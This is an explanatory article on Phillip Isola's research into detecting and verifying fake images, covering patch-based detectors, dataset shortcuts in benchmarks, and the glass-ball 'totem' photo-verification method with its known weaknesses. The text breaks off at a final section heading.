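# Phillip Isola's research on detecting and verifying fake images

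## Phillip Isola and the problem of fake images

Phillip Isola is an associate professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who works on computer vision, the use of computers to get information from images. In 2016 he and three colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley released pix2pix, a program that turns one kind of picture into another, such as a sketch into a photograph. Many artists and hobbyists began using it. He later co-authored two studies on telling real pictures from fake ones. Chai, Bau and colleagues (2020), in *What makes fake images detectable?*, trained software to find the flaws that image generators leave in small areas of a picture. Ma, Chai and colleagues (2022), in *Totems*, put glass balls into a scene before photographing it, so that anyone who altered the photograph would also have to alter the distorted views in the glass to match.

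Students led both projects. Lucy Chai, first author on the 2020 paper, held a graduate fellowship from the US National Science Foundation. Isola is listed last on that paper, the usual place for a senior researcher. The glass-ball project began as Jingwei Ma's MIT thesis, advised by the vision researcher Antonio Torralba. Ma (2021) set out the idea in *Totems*, a year before the paper with the same short title. Isola is the sixth of that paper's seven authors.

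### From pix2pix to fake images

Before working on image generation, Isola took his doctorate in brain and cognitive sciences at MIT and then joined a Berkeley laboratory that worked purely on computer science, according to MIT EECS's *Understanding the nuances of human-like intelligence*, a profile from November 2025. At Berkeley, Isola, Zhu and colleagues showed in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* (2016) that a single method could handle tasks for which researchers had previously built separate tools, such as colouring a black-and-white photograph, drawing a street map from an aerial view, or turning the outline of a handbag into a picture of one. The software learned each task from pairs of example images supplied by the user. For building façades, training on 400 images for less than two hours on one graphics card gave decent results. The group published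 its code, and other people soon used it in ways the researchers had not planned. Christopher Hesse's *edges2cats*, for example, turns any line drawing into a cat.

The pictures were not yet very convincing. Isola and colleagues showed about 50 online workers per method a real and a generated image for one second each, then asked which was fake. Aerial photographs that pix2pix had made from maps fooled them in 18.9% of trials, and colourised photographs in 22.5%, while guessing would have given 50%. People spot fakes from modern generators only about half the time, according to *Unmasking deepfakes with AI*, from the Quebec research institute Mila. The tests may differ in design, so the figures are not directly comparable, but fakes have clearly become harder to spot.

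In a May 2019 Q&A with MIT News, Isola linked the ease of making such pictures to their misuse, saying that it no longer took an expert in video editing to make a politician appear to say something the politician never said. This is the closest thing on record to an explanation of why he took up detection after building image generators. The way pix2pix learns also made detection a short technical step from generation.

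### How a generator learns, and what it leaves behind

A generator is a trained model that produces images. Isola (2023), in *Generative Models of Images*, explains it as the reverse of a classifier, which takes in a picture and returns a label such as "bird". A generator takes in the label and returns a picture. Since many pictures fit the label, random numbers determine the details the label doesn't specify. Isola compares these numbers to dice, one for the bird's colour, another for its size or the angle of view.

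pix2pix belongs to a type called the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which two neural networks train together. The generator *G* turns random numbers *z* into an image *G(z)*. The discriminator *D* takes an image and returns a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the image is real. Training pulls one quantity in two directions:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{y}[\log D(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

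*y* is a real image and 𝔼 is an average over many images. The sum is high when *D* gives real images a number near 1 and generated images a number near 0. If *D* gives 0.9 to a typical real image and 0.1 to a typical fake, the sum is log 0.9 + log(1 − 0.1), or about −0.21. If *G* improves until *D* returns 0.5 for every image, the sum falls to about −1.39. The software alternates between a small change to *D* that raises the sum and a small change to *G* that lowers it.

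In pix2pix, both networks also receive the input picture, and *G* is also penalized for every pixel that differs from the correct answer. Used alone, this penalty produces blurry images, because blur is the safest guess when several sharp answers are possible. A discriminator can easily tell a blurry image from a real photograph, so adversarial training removes the blur.

The discriminator in pix2pix scores small squares of the picture, called patches, and averages the results. Isola and colleagues compared four patch sizes on street scenes that pix2pix had generated from label maps, which mark where the road, the cars and the buildings go. A separate recognition network then labelled each pixel of the finished pictures. Its labels matched the maps for 66% of pixels when the discriminator had used patches of 70 by 70 pixels, 65% with patches of 16 by 16, 39% with single pixels and 42% with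 the whole image. Real photographs scored 80%. Isola and colleagues suggested that the whole-image discriminator may have done poorly because it is deeper, has many more parameters and may be harder to train. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the flaws in generated pictures are mostly small and local, though Chai and colleagues worked from a similar idea four years later.

Like a discriminator, a detector classifies an image, or part of one, as real or fake. A discriminator trains against one generator, but a useful detector has to work on images from generators that had no part in its training. Detectors pick up artifacts, the traces that generation, editing or file handling leave in the pixels. *Redefining Generalization in Visual Domains* (2025) surveys attempts to find them in the balance of fine and coarse detail, in local texture, and in the faint noise that remains once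 the visible content is removed. Other detectors use the general-purpose features of large pretrained models instead of searching for particular traces.

The definition should include file handling because it can distort a detector's score. If all the real pictures are in one format and all the fakes in another, a detector can get a perfect score by telling the formats apart, as Chai and colleagues found in their early experiments.

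The similarity between detector and discriminator also helps forgers, because anyone who has a copy of a detector can train a generator against it, as in a GAN. Chai and colleagues call this a cat-and-mouse problem and concede that no method at the time was completely bulletproof. Generators change for other reasons too. Most of those in the 2020 study are GANs, but Optics & Photonics News' *Generating and Detecting Deepfakes* reported in February 2025 that diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, had largely overtaken GANs. Isola told MIT News in 2019 that GANs might fade but that generative models were here to stay.

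### Scoring a detector

Chai and colleagues report their results as average precision (AP), which measures how well a detector ranks fakes above real images. The detector gives every image a score for how fake it looks, and the tester sorts the images with the most suspicious at the top. Going down the list, the tester stops at each fake and works out what share of the images so far are fakes. AP is the average of those shares. Take six images, three of them fake:

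| Rank | Image | Share of fakes down to this rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | fake | 1 of 1 = 100% |
| 2 | fake | 2 of 2 = 100% |
| 3 | real | |
| 4 | fake | 3 of 4 = 75% |
| 5 | real | |
| 6 | real | |

The AP is (100 + 100 + 75) / 3, or 91.7. If the real image in third place had swapped with the fake below it, the AP would have been 100. On a large test set, a detector that ranks images at random scores about the same as the percentage of fakes in the set. Chai and colleagues generated as many fake faces as they had real ones, so chance is about 50 for those tests. A detector can also score below chance. In this example, the AP would be 38.3 if all three real images ranked above the fakes.

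AP doesn't show where to draw the line between real and fake. If a detector gave every fake a score of 0.4 and every real image 0.1, it would rank them perfectly and have an AP of 100, but with a cut-off of 0.5 it would miss every fake. A researcher with thousands of labelled images can move the cut-off, but someone with a single doubtful picture has nothing to rank it against, so a high AP is less useful to them than it seems.

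### Invented pictures and altered photographs

A fake image may be entirely generated, in which case the person in it may never have existed. It may also be a real photograph that somebody altered, for example by pasting in another face or removing a bystander. pix2pix and its successors can produce both kinds, but they leave different evidence in each.

Any patch of a fully generated image may contain an artifact, even in the background, but most pixels in an altered photograph came from a camera, so a detector that averages over the whole image has only a small area of evidence. Chai and colleagues explain that when their training examples contain a fake face on a real background, the same background appears in both the real and fake examples, so the detector can't learn anything from it and its predictions there stay uncertain. They tested both kinds of fake, though most of their experiments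 concern fully generated faces.

Ma and colleagues try to detect whether a photograph has been altered, for example by a criminal who edits himself out of a picture of the crime scene. Their method compares the camera's direct view of a scene with what the glass objects show of it, so it requires a real scene in which someone had placed those objects. It can't check a portrait of a nonexistent person found online, because there is nothing to compare. Chai and colleagues address a different question, whether a picture shows signs of having been made by a machine.

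### What Isola has said about remedies

Isola gave the 2019 interview just before GANocracy, a workshop at MIT that he helped to organise. The organisers were calling for "GANtidotes" against the misuse of GANs. Isola said he was "definitely concerned" about misleading content. He thought that if everyone responded by no longer trusting what they saw online, people would risk losing touch with reality, and he wanted to keep a future in which "seeing is believing". He named two kinds of technical remedy: detectors that look for telltale artifacts, and cryptographic signatures that show nobody has edited a photograph since it was taken. He was optimistic that the problem could be solved because there were a lot of ideas for solving it. Neither of his own two studies had yet appeared.

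Isola returned to the subject at an MIT panel on generative AI in the spring of 2023. Gordon (2023) reported that April, in *MIT CSAIL researchers discuss frontiers of generative AI*, that Isola had pointed to watermarking as a newer way to tell whether a machine had made an image or a text. In the same report, Armando Solar-Lezama, another MIT professor on the panel, warned that technical solutions alone will not solve the problem.

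Isola seems to have made no later public statement on fake images. The 2025 profile does not discuss them. On his home page, which lists papers up to 2026, he says his current questions are how far different models come to represent the world in similar ways and how intelligence can emerge without imitating the products of another intelligence. Whether he is still optimistic is unknown.

### Three kinds of check

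The signatures and watermarks Isola mentioned both add information to the file. A cryptographic signature is a code that the signer computes from the file with a secret key, and any later change to the file breaks the match. It can protect a provenance record, which states where the picture came from and how it has been edited. A watermark is a signal hidden in the picture itself that software can read. A camera's signature can help authenticate a real photograph, while a watermark of the sort Isola mentioned can identify a generated one. Both methods depend on other people. *Combating Falsification of Speech Videos with Live Optical Signatures*, a Columbia University project, objects that file credentials work only if everyone who handles a video, from the person filming to the last editor, adds them and leaves them in place. Ma and colleagues also describe an "analog hole", in which printing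 a signed picture on paper removes its digital protection.

Placing something in the scene before anyone takes the picture avoids some of these problems. Ma and colleagues use glass objects, which they call totems, that appear in the photograph no matter who takes it or what file format it ends up in. This gives control to the person in the photograph rather than the photographer, whom that person may have good reason not to trust. The Columbia group's system, VeriLight, does something similar with light. It shines a coded signal, too faint for people to notice, on the site of a speech, and every camera in the audience records it along with the speaker. Unlike a digital signature, totems don't prove who sent the picture.

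Most pictures that people doubt have no signature, watermark or glass ball in the corner, so only the pixels are left to examine. Ma and colleagues call this kind of check passive, because people who want protection can do nothing beforehand and must trust an algorithm to detect the traces a forger leaves. Its great advantage is that the photographer doesn't have to do anything, so one can at least try it on any picture.

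## Training a detector on small patches of an image

Chai and colleagues guessed that generators differ in how they lay out a whole face but make similar mistakes in small areas such as hair. So they built detectors that classify each patch separately, which keeps the layout of the face from influencing the decision. In most of the experiments, they trained the detectors on fakes from one generator, the 2017 Progressive GAN (ProGAN), and real portraits from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity photographs. They then tested the detectors on fakes from other generators.

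### Giving real and fake files the same history

To keep the detector from relying on differences in file format, Chai and colleagues pass each real photograph through the same loading and resizing steps used to prepare it for the generator's training, then save it as a lossless PNG. They also save the generator's output as PNGs, then resize every image to 128 by 128 pixels with the same method.

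To measure the effect of handling real and fake images differently, Chai and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer recognition network, on ProGAN fakes. They tested it on fakes from a later generator, StyleGAN2, mixed with real faces from FFHQ, a more varied collection. With identical handling, the AP was 52.37, about what a random ranking would give. When they saved one class as JPEG and the other as PNG in both the training and test sets, the AP rose to 100. Resizing the two classes by different methods gave 99.09. The network had learned nothing more about StyleGAN2. It was detecting traces of the different handling, which survived a later step that resized all the images in the same way. A researcher who saw only the 100 could reasonably have concluded that the network could detect fakes from any generator.

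Builders of later datasets have made the same mistake. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a set of FFHQ photographs and StyleGAN fakes in which all the real files share one JPEG compression table and all the fakes share another, so the settings stored at the start of a file reveal whether the image is real. In GenImage, a large benchmark covering eight generators, the real images are JPEGs and the fakes are PNGs. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) reports that one detector seemed to improve when the testers heavily compressed every GenImage picture. Saving all the pictures in the same way beforehand halved this apparent gain.

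The plainest case came to light in November 2026, when *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) reported that all 14,863 real images in Chameleon, a widely used benchmark of pictures from the web, are exactly 500 pixels wide, while only one of its 11,170 fakes is. Sorting the images by width alone would therefore give a nearly perfect score. The detectors that Pandey tested hardly used this shortcut, because they first resize or crop every picture to a fixed square. Removing the shortcut lowered their scores by at most 3.6 percentage points. A detector that takes in the picture's proportions could exploit it fully.

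Saving all the images again in one format doesn't always remove the differences left by their original formats. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), the real images came as WebP files and the fakes as JPEGs. If the researchers had converted both to JPEG, only the fakes would have been JPEG-compressed twice, and a detector could have learned to spot the double compression instead. It is safer to process real and fake images the same way from the start, as Chai and colleagues tried to do, though they concede that they don't know exactly how the real photographs had been processed before they entered the datasets.

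### Cutting the network short

A recognition network processes an image in layers. After the first layer, each output depends on a few neighbouring pixels, and every further layer widens that region, called the receptive field, until one output can depend on the whole image. Chai and colleagues' main model is Xception, a recognition network made of 12 blocks of layers. To make a truncated classifier, they keep only the first few blocks and add one small layer that turns the features at each position into probabilities of "real" and "fake".

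Truncating Xception after Block 2 gives a classifier with a receptive field 43 pixels wide, about a seventh of the width of the 299-pixel face image. The truncated classifier has 0.19 million parameters, compared with 20.8 million for the full network. It applies the same parameters to every patch, and the patches overlap, so each image supplies many training examples for a small model.

### Scoring each patch and taking the average

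During training, every patch of a real image counts as real and every patch of a fake counts as fake. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the cross-entropy averaged over patches:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{i,j} \sum_{t} y_t \log f^t(x_{i,j})$$

|P| is the number of patches, and *f^t* is the probability that the network gives to label *t* for the patch at position *(i, j)*. *y_t* is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the other. The formula printed in the paper omits the minus sign, and anyone who minimised it as printed would be training the network to be wrong.

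To judge a whole image, the detector averages the patch probabilities and picks the label with the higher average. Suppose a fake image has four patches with fake probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The average is 0.65, so the detector labels the image fake. The loss is the average of −log 0.9, −log 0.8, −log 0.6 and −log 0.3, or about 0.51, and the last patch accounts for more than half of it. Training therefore continues to push the network to correct its error on that patch, even though the image is already labeled correctly.

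If the altered patch of an edited photograph scores 0.9 and three untouched patches score 0.3 each, the average is 0.45 and the photograph passes as real. The detector can also display the patch scores as a heatmap, which might still help a person find the altered patch.

Chai and colleagues also made the training fakes harder to detect. For each real portrait, they searched for the random numbers that make ProGAN produce the closest copy, and they added these copies to the fakes as "reprojected images". When a training batch contains both a portrait and its copy, the network can use little except the generator's flaws to tell them apart. Adding the copies usually improved detection. For a network cut after Block 3, it raised AP on StyleGAN2 faces from 87.78 to 91.45.

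### How far the training carries over

The strongest competing detector in these tests classifies the whole image at once and relies on varied training data. It comes from *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, published the same year, in which Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a 50-layer ResNet on 720,000 images, half of them real and half from ProGAN models for 20 categories of object. They randomly blurred or JPEG-compressed some of the images during training so that the network could not depend on traces that blurring and compression destroy. This step raised AP from 67.0 to 98.1 on pictures from GauGAN, a generator not used in training. But it lowered AP from 93.6 to 63.9 on photographs that a program had enlarged and sharpened, where the evidence lies in the finest detail. Chai and colleagues trained this detector further on faces before comparing it with theirs.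 They used two versions, one with blur and compression each applied to 10% of images and the other with each applied to 50%.

The easiest test changed only the size of the generator's output. The classifiers trained on fakes from a ProGAN that makes 128-pixel faces and were tested on fakes from one that makes 1,024-pixel faces. ResNet-18 scored 80.17, Xception cut after Block 2 scored 99.98, and the detector from Wang and colleagues scored 99.83. When two ProGANs differed only in their random training seed, ResNet-18 lost up to five points, while the truncated classifiers stayed at 100.

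Detection is harder when both the generator and the collection of faces differ from those used in training. On StyleGAN2 faces from FFHQ, the full Xception network scored 74.33, the better version of the Wang detector 85.27, and Xception cut after Block 3 91.45. Chai and colleagues also tested two generators that are not GANs: Glow, which builds an image through a series of reversible steps, and a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), a simpler statistical model without the convolutional layers of the others.

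| Detector | Receptive field (pixels) | Glow | GMM | StyleGAN, FFHQ | StyleGAN2, FFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception, Block 1 | 19 | 95.48 | 76.21 | 81.35 | 77.40 |
| Xception, Block 2 | 43 | 67.49 | 91.38 | 90.12 | 90.85 |
| Xception, Block 3 | 91 | 74.98 | 80.96 | 92.91 | 91.45 |
| Xception, Block 4 | 187 | 66.79 | 42.82 | 95.85 | 90.62 |
| Xception, Block 5 | 263 | 60.44 | 48.92 | 93.09 | 89.08 |
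| Full Xception | whole image | 55.85 | 40.98 | 85.69 | 74.33 |
| Wang and colleagues, 10% | whole image | 90.46 | 50.65 | 90.48 | 85.27 |
| Wang and colleagues, 50% | whole image | 97.32 | 73.33 | 88.98 | 84.58 |

Training on small patches doesn't always produce the better detector. On images from Glow, the best truncated classifier scored 95.48, while the Wang detector scored 97.32. Chai and colleagues had left the reprojected images out of the truncated classifier's training, and when they included them, it scored only 82.39.

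The best place to cut also varies from one test to the next. Block 4 is the best choice for StyleGAN faces from FFHQ, but its ranking is worse than random for the GMM. Testing on new images from the ProGAN that supplied the training fakes doesn't help with the choice, because all five cuts have an AP of 100 there. Block 2 looks like the safest choice, since it stays above 90 on everything in the table except Glow, but this is clear only from the test results, so someone facing an unknown generator would have to guess.

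Cutting a network short reduces both its number of parameters and its receptive field, and either could explain the better transfer. To separate the two effects, Chai and colleagues added two blocks to the Block 2 model, modified so that each output still depended on the same 43 pixels. On the GMM, the enlarged model scored 91.54, almost the same as the original Block 2 model, while the ordinary Block 4 model, with its wider receptive field, scored 42.82. On StyleGAN2, the enlarged model scored a point and a half lower than the original. The receptive field therefore seems to matter more than the number of parameters, at least for these faces, although a wider one can sometimes help, as in the StyleGAN column.

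The detectors did a little worse on female faces. A separate classifier sorted the test faces by sex, and on Glow images AP was 96.6 for faces it labelled male and 93.9 for female. The gap on StyleGAN2 was about the same size. Female faces made up about two thirds of the CelebA-HQ and ProGAN test images, so a shortage of them is not the obvious explanation.

### Which patches give a fake away

Chai and colleagues used a face-labelling network to identify what the patch with the most decisive score in each image showed, which was most often hair or background. In fakes, many of these patches contained a boundary, such as the line where hair meets skin, which is crisp in a photograph and apparently difficult for a generator to imitate. The researchers also searched for a change to ProGAN's random numbers that would make the detector rate its faces as more fake. The altered faces had more elaborate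 hair and smiles that showed more teeth.

The location of the decisive patches depends on the detector as well as the generator. When Chai and colleagues trained the detector without the reprojected images, the decisive patches fell less often on the background, even though the test fakes were the same. A heatmap shows where one detector found evidence, and there may be flaws elsewhere that it never learned to use.

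The results were different for edited faces, which Chai and colleagues took from FaceForensics++, a collection of videos altered by four methods. Deepfakes and FaceSwap replace one person's face with another's, while Face2Face and Neural Textures change a person's expression. After training on Face2Face, the detectors relied mostly on the mouth to recognise Deepfakes and Neural Textures, followed by the eyes or nose, although they had not been given the location of the face.

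Detectors transferred much less well between the four methods than between face generators. A truncated ResNet trained on Face2Face scored 84.39 on Deepfakes, compared with 66.12 for the full Xception. On FaceSwap, which fits a 3D model to the face and pastes the result into the scene, no detector trained on another method scored above 63.52, whether it used patches or the whole image. Training on FaceSwap helped little with the other three. This would make sense if generators share local flaws because they are built alike, since FaceSwap is an older cut-and-paste technique. Wang and colleagues' detector similarly did no better than chance on faces reshaped in Photoshop.

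### A generator trained to evade the detector

Chai and colleagues also played the forger. They took a working detector *C*, kept it fixed, and continued training ProGAN with an extra term in its objective:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \left[ \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(G, D) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}(G, C) \right]$$

The first term is the usual adversarial loss between generator and discriminator, which keeps the faces realistic. The second is small when *C* labels the generator's output as real. The new faces looked much like the old ones, but the detector's accuracy fell from 100% to below 65%. AP fell less, so many fakes must still have ranked above the real images despite scoring below the cut-off.

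They then trained a new detector on images from the altered generator, and accuracy recovered. Fewer of the patches that decided its results were in the background than before, and more were on facial features. Hair still helped identify fakes. The generator had apparently cleaned up plain backgrounds but not the more complicated textures.

So evading one detector did not make the fakes undetectable. But Chai and colleagues trained the new detector on fresh fakes known to come from the altered generator, and did not train the generator again to fool it. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether hair would eventually become less useful for detection, as the background did. A real forger would be unlikely to supply labelled examples, and may not need to alter the generator at all. As Wang and colleagues point out, someone who wants a single convincing fake can generate many and keep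 one that the detector misses.

### Patch detectors in 2026

The closest successor is *Look Closer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, September 2026), which keeps the separate loss for each patch and the averaging of probabilities. Instead of truncating the network, they cut up to 64 squares out of the image, each 64 pixels wide, and run each one through a complete network. A ResNet-50 trained this way on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 classified 95.40% of GenImage pictures correctly, against 75.06% for the same network on whole images. When they used the same squares but applied the loss only to the image's average, accuracy was 72.40%, which suggests that each patch needs its own loss.

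These figures probably overstate the detector's accuracy by a lot. Zhang and colleagues say that they chose the 95.40% version because it did best on the test images, and that their comparisons can't establish how large the gain is or even whether it is a gain. GenImage also stores its photographs as JPEGs and its fakes as PNGs, and they acknowledge that small crops can still contain differences in compression. On Chameleon, their best version missed more than 60% of the fakes.

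Other groups have replaced the averaging. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* that averaging dilutes the evidence when only a few patches are flawed, so they compare the whole set of patch features with those of real reference images. On nine mostly older generators, their method scored a random fake above a random real image 95.65% of the time, compared with 90.14% for a detector that pooled the image into one description and 94.43% for patch voting with the best cut-off.

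*PatchHead* (Qi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) adds a small layer that combines the features of neighbouring patches from DINOv3, a large pretrained vision network. Its balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on real and fake images, was 94.6% across nine benchmarks. This was only 0.7 points better than using the same network's single summary of the whole image. Simply averaging the patch features was slightly worse than using the summary. "Patch" has a looser meaning here than it did in 2020, because each patch's features in DINOv3 also depend on the rest of the image.

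Results on the newest material are much poorer. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that PGC, a 2026 detector that relies on the strongest local cues, had a balanced accuracy of 50.46% on pictures that had circulated online. *AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested published detectors on 26 generators from 2025 and 2026, with equal numbers of real and fake images. It did not test the 2020 truncated classifiers, but it did test LaDeDa, a 2024 detector that also scores small patches. As released, LaDeDa was right 50.7% of the time, because it labelled almost everything real and caught 1.7% of the fakes. A different cut-off would not have made it accurate, since its AP was only 58.6. The Wang detector, as released, was right 52.8% of the time.

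Ding and colleagues then retrained both detectors on 12,660 images from the new benchmark. LaDeDa rose to 83.1% and the Wang detector, which judges the whole image, rose to 84.8%. The old designs can evidently learn to recognise new generators from examples. But the training images included fakes from all 26 generators, so the earlier scores near 50% are a better guide to how the detectors would do on a generator that nobody has collected examples from.

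## Checking a photograph against glass objects in the scene

Ma and colleagues' method only compares the direct view of the scene with the view in the glass objects, or totems, so it needs no examples of fakes to train on. It therefore avoids the patch detectors' trouble with unfamiliar generators.

### The photograph and its signature

Alice, the person in the photograph, owns the totems and places them in the scene. Eve takes the picture or passes it on, and may alter it. Bob receives the picture and checks it. Unlike Eve, he knows the totems' exact shape, size and refractive index, which measures how strongly a material bends light.

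A photograph of scene *x* with totem *t* in it has two parts: *f(x)*, the scene recorded directly, and *f_t(x)*, the same scene as it appears through the totem. Eve can use ordinary editing software to make *f(x)* show a different scene, but to fool Bob she must also work out how that scene would have looked through the glass. Ma and colleagues want the pair of views to be easy to check but hard to fake. They also want as much of the scene as possible to affect the view through the glass, because the totem can't protect the parts that don't. They suggest that objects that distort sound could protect recorded speech in the same way, but they did not test this.

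They liken *f_t(x)* to a digital signature, but the likeness is loose. A digital signature either matches or it doesn't, while the two views in a totem photograph never match perfectly, so Bob has to decide how large a mismatch is suspicious. Anyone can check a digital signature with a public key, and only the signer holds the secret one. Checking a totem photograph requires the secret, which would also help someone forge a photograph, so Bob can't publish the totems' properties for newspapers to run the check themselves.

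Isola had worked on a related problem seven years earlier. In *SparkleVision*, Zhang, Isola and Adelson (2015) photographed a glitter-covered surface that reflected a computer screen. Each flake is a tiny mirror facing a different direction, so the photograph contains a scrambled version of the screen's image. They described the scrambling as *y = Ax*, where *x* is the light from the screen, *y* is the photograph and *A* is a matrix. They measured *A* by displaying test images, then used it to recover new images well enough to recognise objects and faces. The measurement had to be accurate because, in simulation, a little noise while measuring *A* caused about 13 times as much error as the same noise in the final photograph.

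Totems rely on the same imbalance between someone who knows the scrambling and someone who doesn't. In Ma's thesis, a totem could be any reflective or refractive object. The 2022 experiments use only clear balls, because they are easy to buy and software can calculate, without test images, how they bend light.

### From the glass to the camera's view

Bob first draws a mask over the pixels of each ball. Lines from the camera through the edge of the mask form a cone that just touches the ball. Bob knows the ball's radius *R*, so he can calculate the distance from the camera to the ball's centre as *R* / sin *α*, where *α* is the cone's half-angle. For example, a ball with a radius of 4 cm and a half-angle of 2.3 degrees is about 1 metre away. If Bob draws that ball's mask 2% too wide, the calculated distance is about 2 cm too short.

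The software then follows a ray from the camera through each pixel of the ball. The ray bends once as it enters the glass and again as it leaves. Inside a sphere it meets the back surface at the same angle at which it left the front one, so both bends are equal. For a ray that enters at angle *θ* to the perpendicular, in a ball of index *n*, the total change of direction is

$$\delta = 2\left(\theta - \arcsin\frac{\sin\theta}{n}\right)$$

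For example, a ray that enters a glass ball of refractive index 1.5 at 30 degrees travels at 19.5 degrees inside the glass. It turns by about 10.5 degrees at each surface, or 21.1 degrees in all. A forger who assumes an index of 1.4 would calculate a total turn of 18.2 degrees. Three metres beyond the ball, the forger's ray would be about 15 cm from the correct position, roughly the width of a face.

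Each totem pixel now has a line through the room, and its colour must have come from somewhere along that line. The software uses these lines to fit a radiance field, a 3D model that gives colour and density at each point and viewing direction. The model predicts a pixel's colour by adding up the colours along its line, giving most weight to dense points with nothing in front of them. Ma and colleagues fit the model to totem pixels alone, so an edit to the rest of the photograph can't affect it.

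For the first 100 passes through the data the balls stay where Bob's masks put them. For the remaining 49,900, the software adjusts their positions along with the model, to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{IoU}}$$

The first term is the squared difference between predicted and actual colours in the glass. The second grows when the predicted outline of a ball no longer overlaps its mask. Without this second term, the software could improve the colour match by moving a ball away from its visible position.

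Once the model is ready, the software renders the scene from the camera's position, creating a second version of the photograph using only what is visible in the glass. Only part of this version is usable, so the software finds the places where enough totem rays land and draws an outline around them. The area inside the outline is the protected region, and the software doesn't check for edits outside it.

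Within the protected region, the software compares the two versions in patches 64 pixels wide. It can add up the colour differences or use LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two patches look to people, which Isola co-authored in 2018. A heatmap highlights the patches that differ most. Ma and colleagues give no cut-off above which a photograph counts as altered, so someone has to interpret the heatmap.

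### How well the check worked

In a simulated room, the rendered view had an average colour error of 0.16 with two totems (glass balls), 0.08 with four and 0.09 with six. Ma and colleagues chose four, because more balls also hide more of the scene. For the real photographs, they put four balls in front of a person, indoors or outdoors, and used the manufacturer's figures for the balls' size and refractive index.

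Adjusting the balls' positions lowered the error on real, unaltered photographs from 0.149 to 0.109. In one simulation, the error fell from 0.173 to 0.103, but it would have been 0.040 with the true positions, so small mistakes in the positions still account for much of the error. A lower colour error doesn't guarantee more accurate positions. In a second simulation, the colour error fell slightly, from 0.057 to 0.054, while the reported position error rose from 0.008 to 0.108.

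The detection test used 37 images. Seven were untouched, seven had a person replaced with background invented by Photoshop's content-aware fill, eight had a person spliced in from another photograph, and 15 had patches of random colour. The scores below are average precision for ranking patches, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Colour patch | Splice | Content-aware fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 0.801 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
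| ManTra-Net | 0.295 | 0.151 | 0.181 |
| Totems, positions not adjusted, LPIPS | 0.954 | 0.449 | 0.489 |
| Totems, positions adjusted, plain colour difference | 0.961 | 0.638 | 0.554 |
| Totems, positions adjusted, LPIPS | 0.946 | 0.739 | 0.666 |

The first two rows show learned detectors that examine only the pixels. Self-consistency, which Minyoung Huh of the totem team earlier helped develop, looks for regions that seem to come from different cameras. Ma and colleagues explain that such methods tend to fail on unfamiliar kinds of scene, and when both parts of a splice share the same camera data. ManTra-Net is sensitive to exact compression traces, which any resizing can disturb. Ma and colleagues had to shrink the images to fit ManTra-Net in their graphics card's memory, so its scores may be a poor guide to how it would do on full-size files.

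A stricter test pooled patches from altered photographs with patches from the untouched ones. With LPIPS, the scores fell to 0.495 for fill, 0.632 for splices and 0.817 for colour patches. Chance was between 0.058 and 0.082, so the check was still picking up real evidence. But for fill and splices, it ranked many genuine patches above altered ones. A forger would make these kinds of edits rather than add a bright random square.

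Thirty-seven images is also a small number, and they are not all independent. The files Ma and colleagues released show the same photograph both untouched and with a colour patch added. They also released the code, camera calibration and masks, but the only edits in the release are colour patches. A reader with a suitable graphics card can therefore repeat the easiest test, but would have to make new fills and splices to repeat the others.

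### Editing the glass as well

None of the scored edits changed the totems. The simplest option for a forger who notices the balls is to crop them out, and Ma and colleagues then treat the picture as unverifiable. That is reasonable, but it means the forger can always turn a protected photograph into an ordinary one. The missing balls would raise suspicion only if viewers knew that Alice never allows herself to be photographed without them.

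Scrambling the totem pixels works less well. If the forger scrambles a small part of the glass, the remaining pixels can still produce a usable reconstruction. If the forger scrambles most of it, the reconstruction looks nothing like the photograph, and Bob can tell that something is wrong. But he can't tell from the heatmap which view the forger altered, because it shows every disagreement in the camera's view.

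A more careful forger moves a person in both the direct view and the glass balls. Ma and colleagues tried this by shifting someone to the same landmark, such as the right edge of a wooden table, in every view. The result looks right to a human viewer, but each ball shows the table from a different viewpoint, so positions that look right in all four need not match a single position in the room. The reconstructed person came out distorted, and the heatmap showed the mismatch. They give only example pictures and no score, so the method's success rate on such edits is unknown.

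A forger can fool the check by changing only colours. If the forger changes a jacket from red to blue in the photograph and in every glass ball, and leaves all the shapes alone, the view reconstructed from the balls also shows a blue jacket and matches the photograph. Bob's secret knowledge of the glass doesn't help here, because recolouring doesn't require the forger to calculate the paths of light rays. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail in this case. Such a forgery can matter, since the colour of a uniform or an armband can change what a photograph seems to prove.

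### What the check costs

Fitting the model takes about five hours on one NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card and must be done from scratch for each photograph. Someone must also draw the masks and supply the camera's calibration, which Ma and colleagues obtained by photographing a checkerboard. Alice uses totems because she doesn't trust the photographer, so it is a weakness that Bob needs measurements of the photographer's camera.

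The check reliably finds only large changes, such as the removal of a whole person. It can't yet detect a changed facial expression or a small object slipped into a hand. Ma and colleagues also found that the protected region shrinks when the balls look small in the picture. They attribute this to their software, which requires the same density of rays no matter how few pixels the balls cover.

They expected most of these limits to matter less as 3D reconstruction improved, but progress with glass has been slow. *Light Field Primitive for Novel View Synthesis* (2026) compared several ways of reconstructing scenes that contain transparent objects and found that methods that model the bending of light did not clearly beat methods that ignore it. Its own method did better, but by "margins that leave refraction far from solved". Bob's task is easier in one respect, because he already knows the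 shape of the glass.

### Keeping the totem secret

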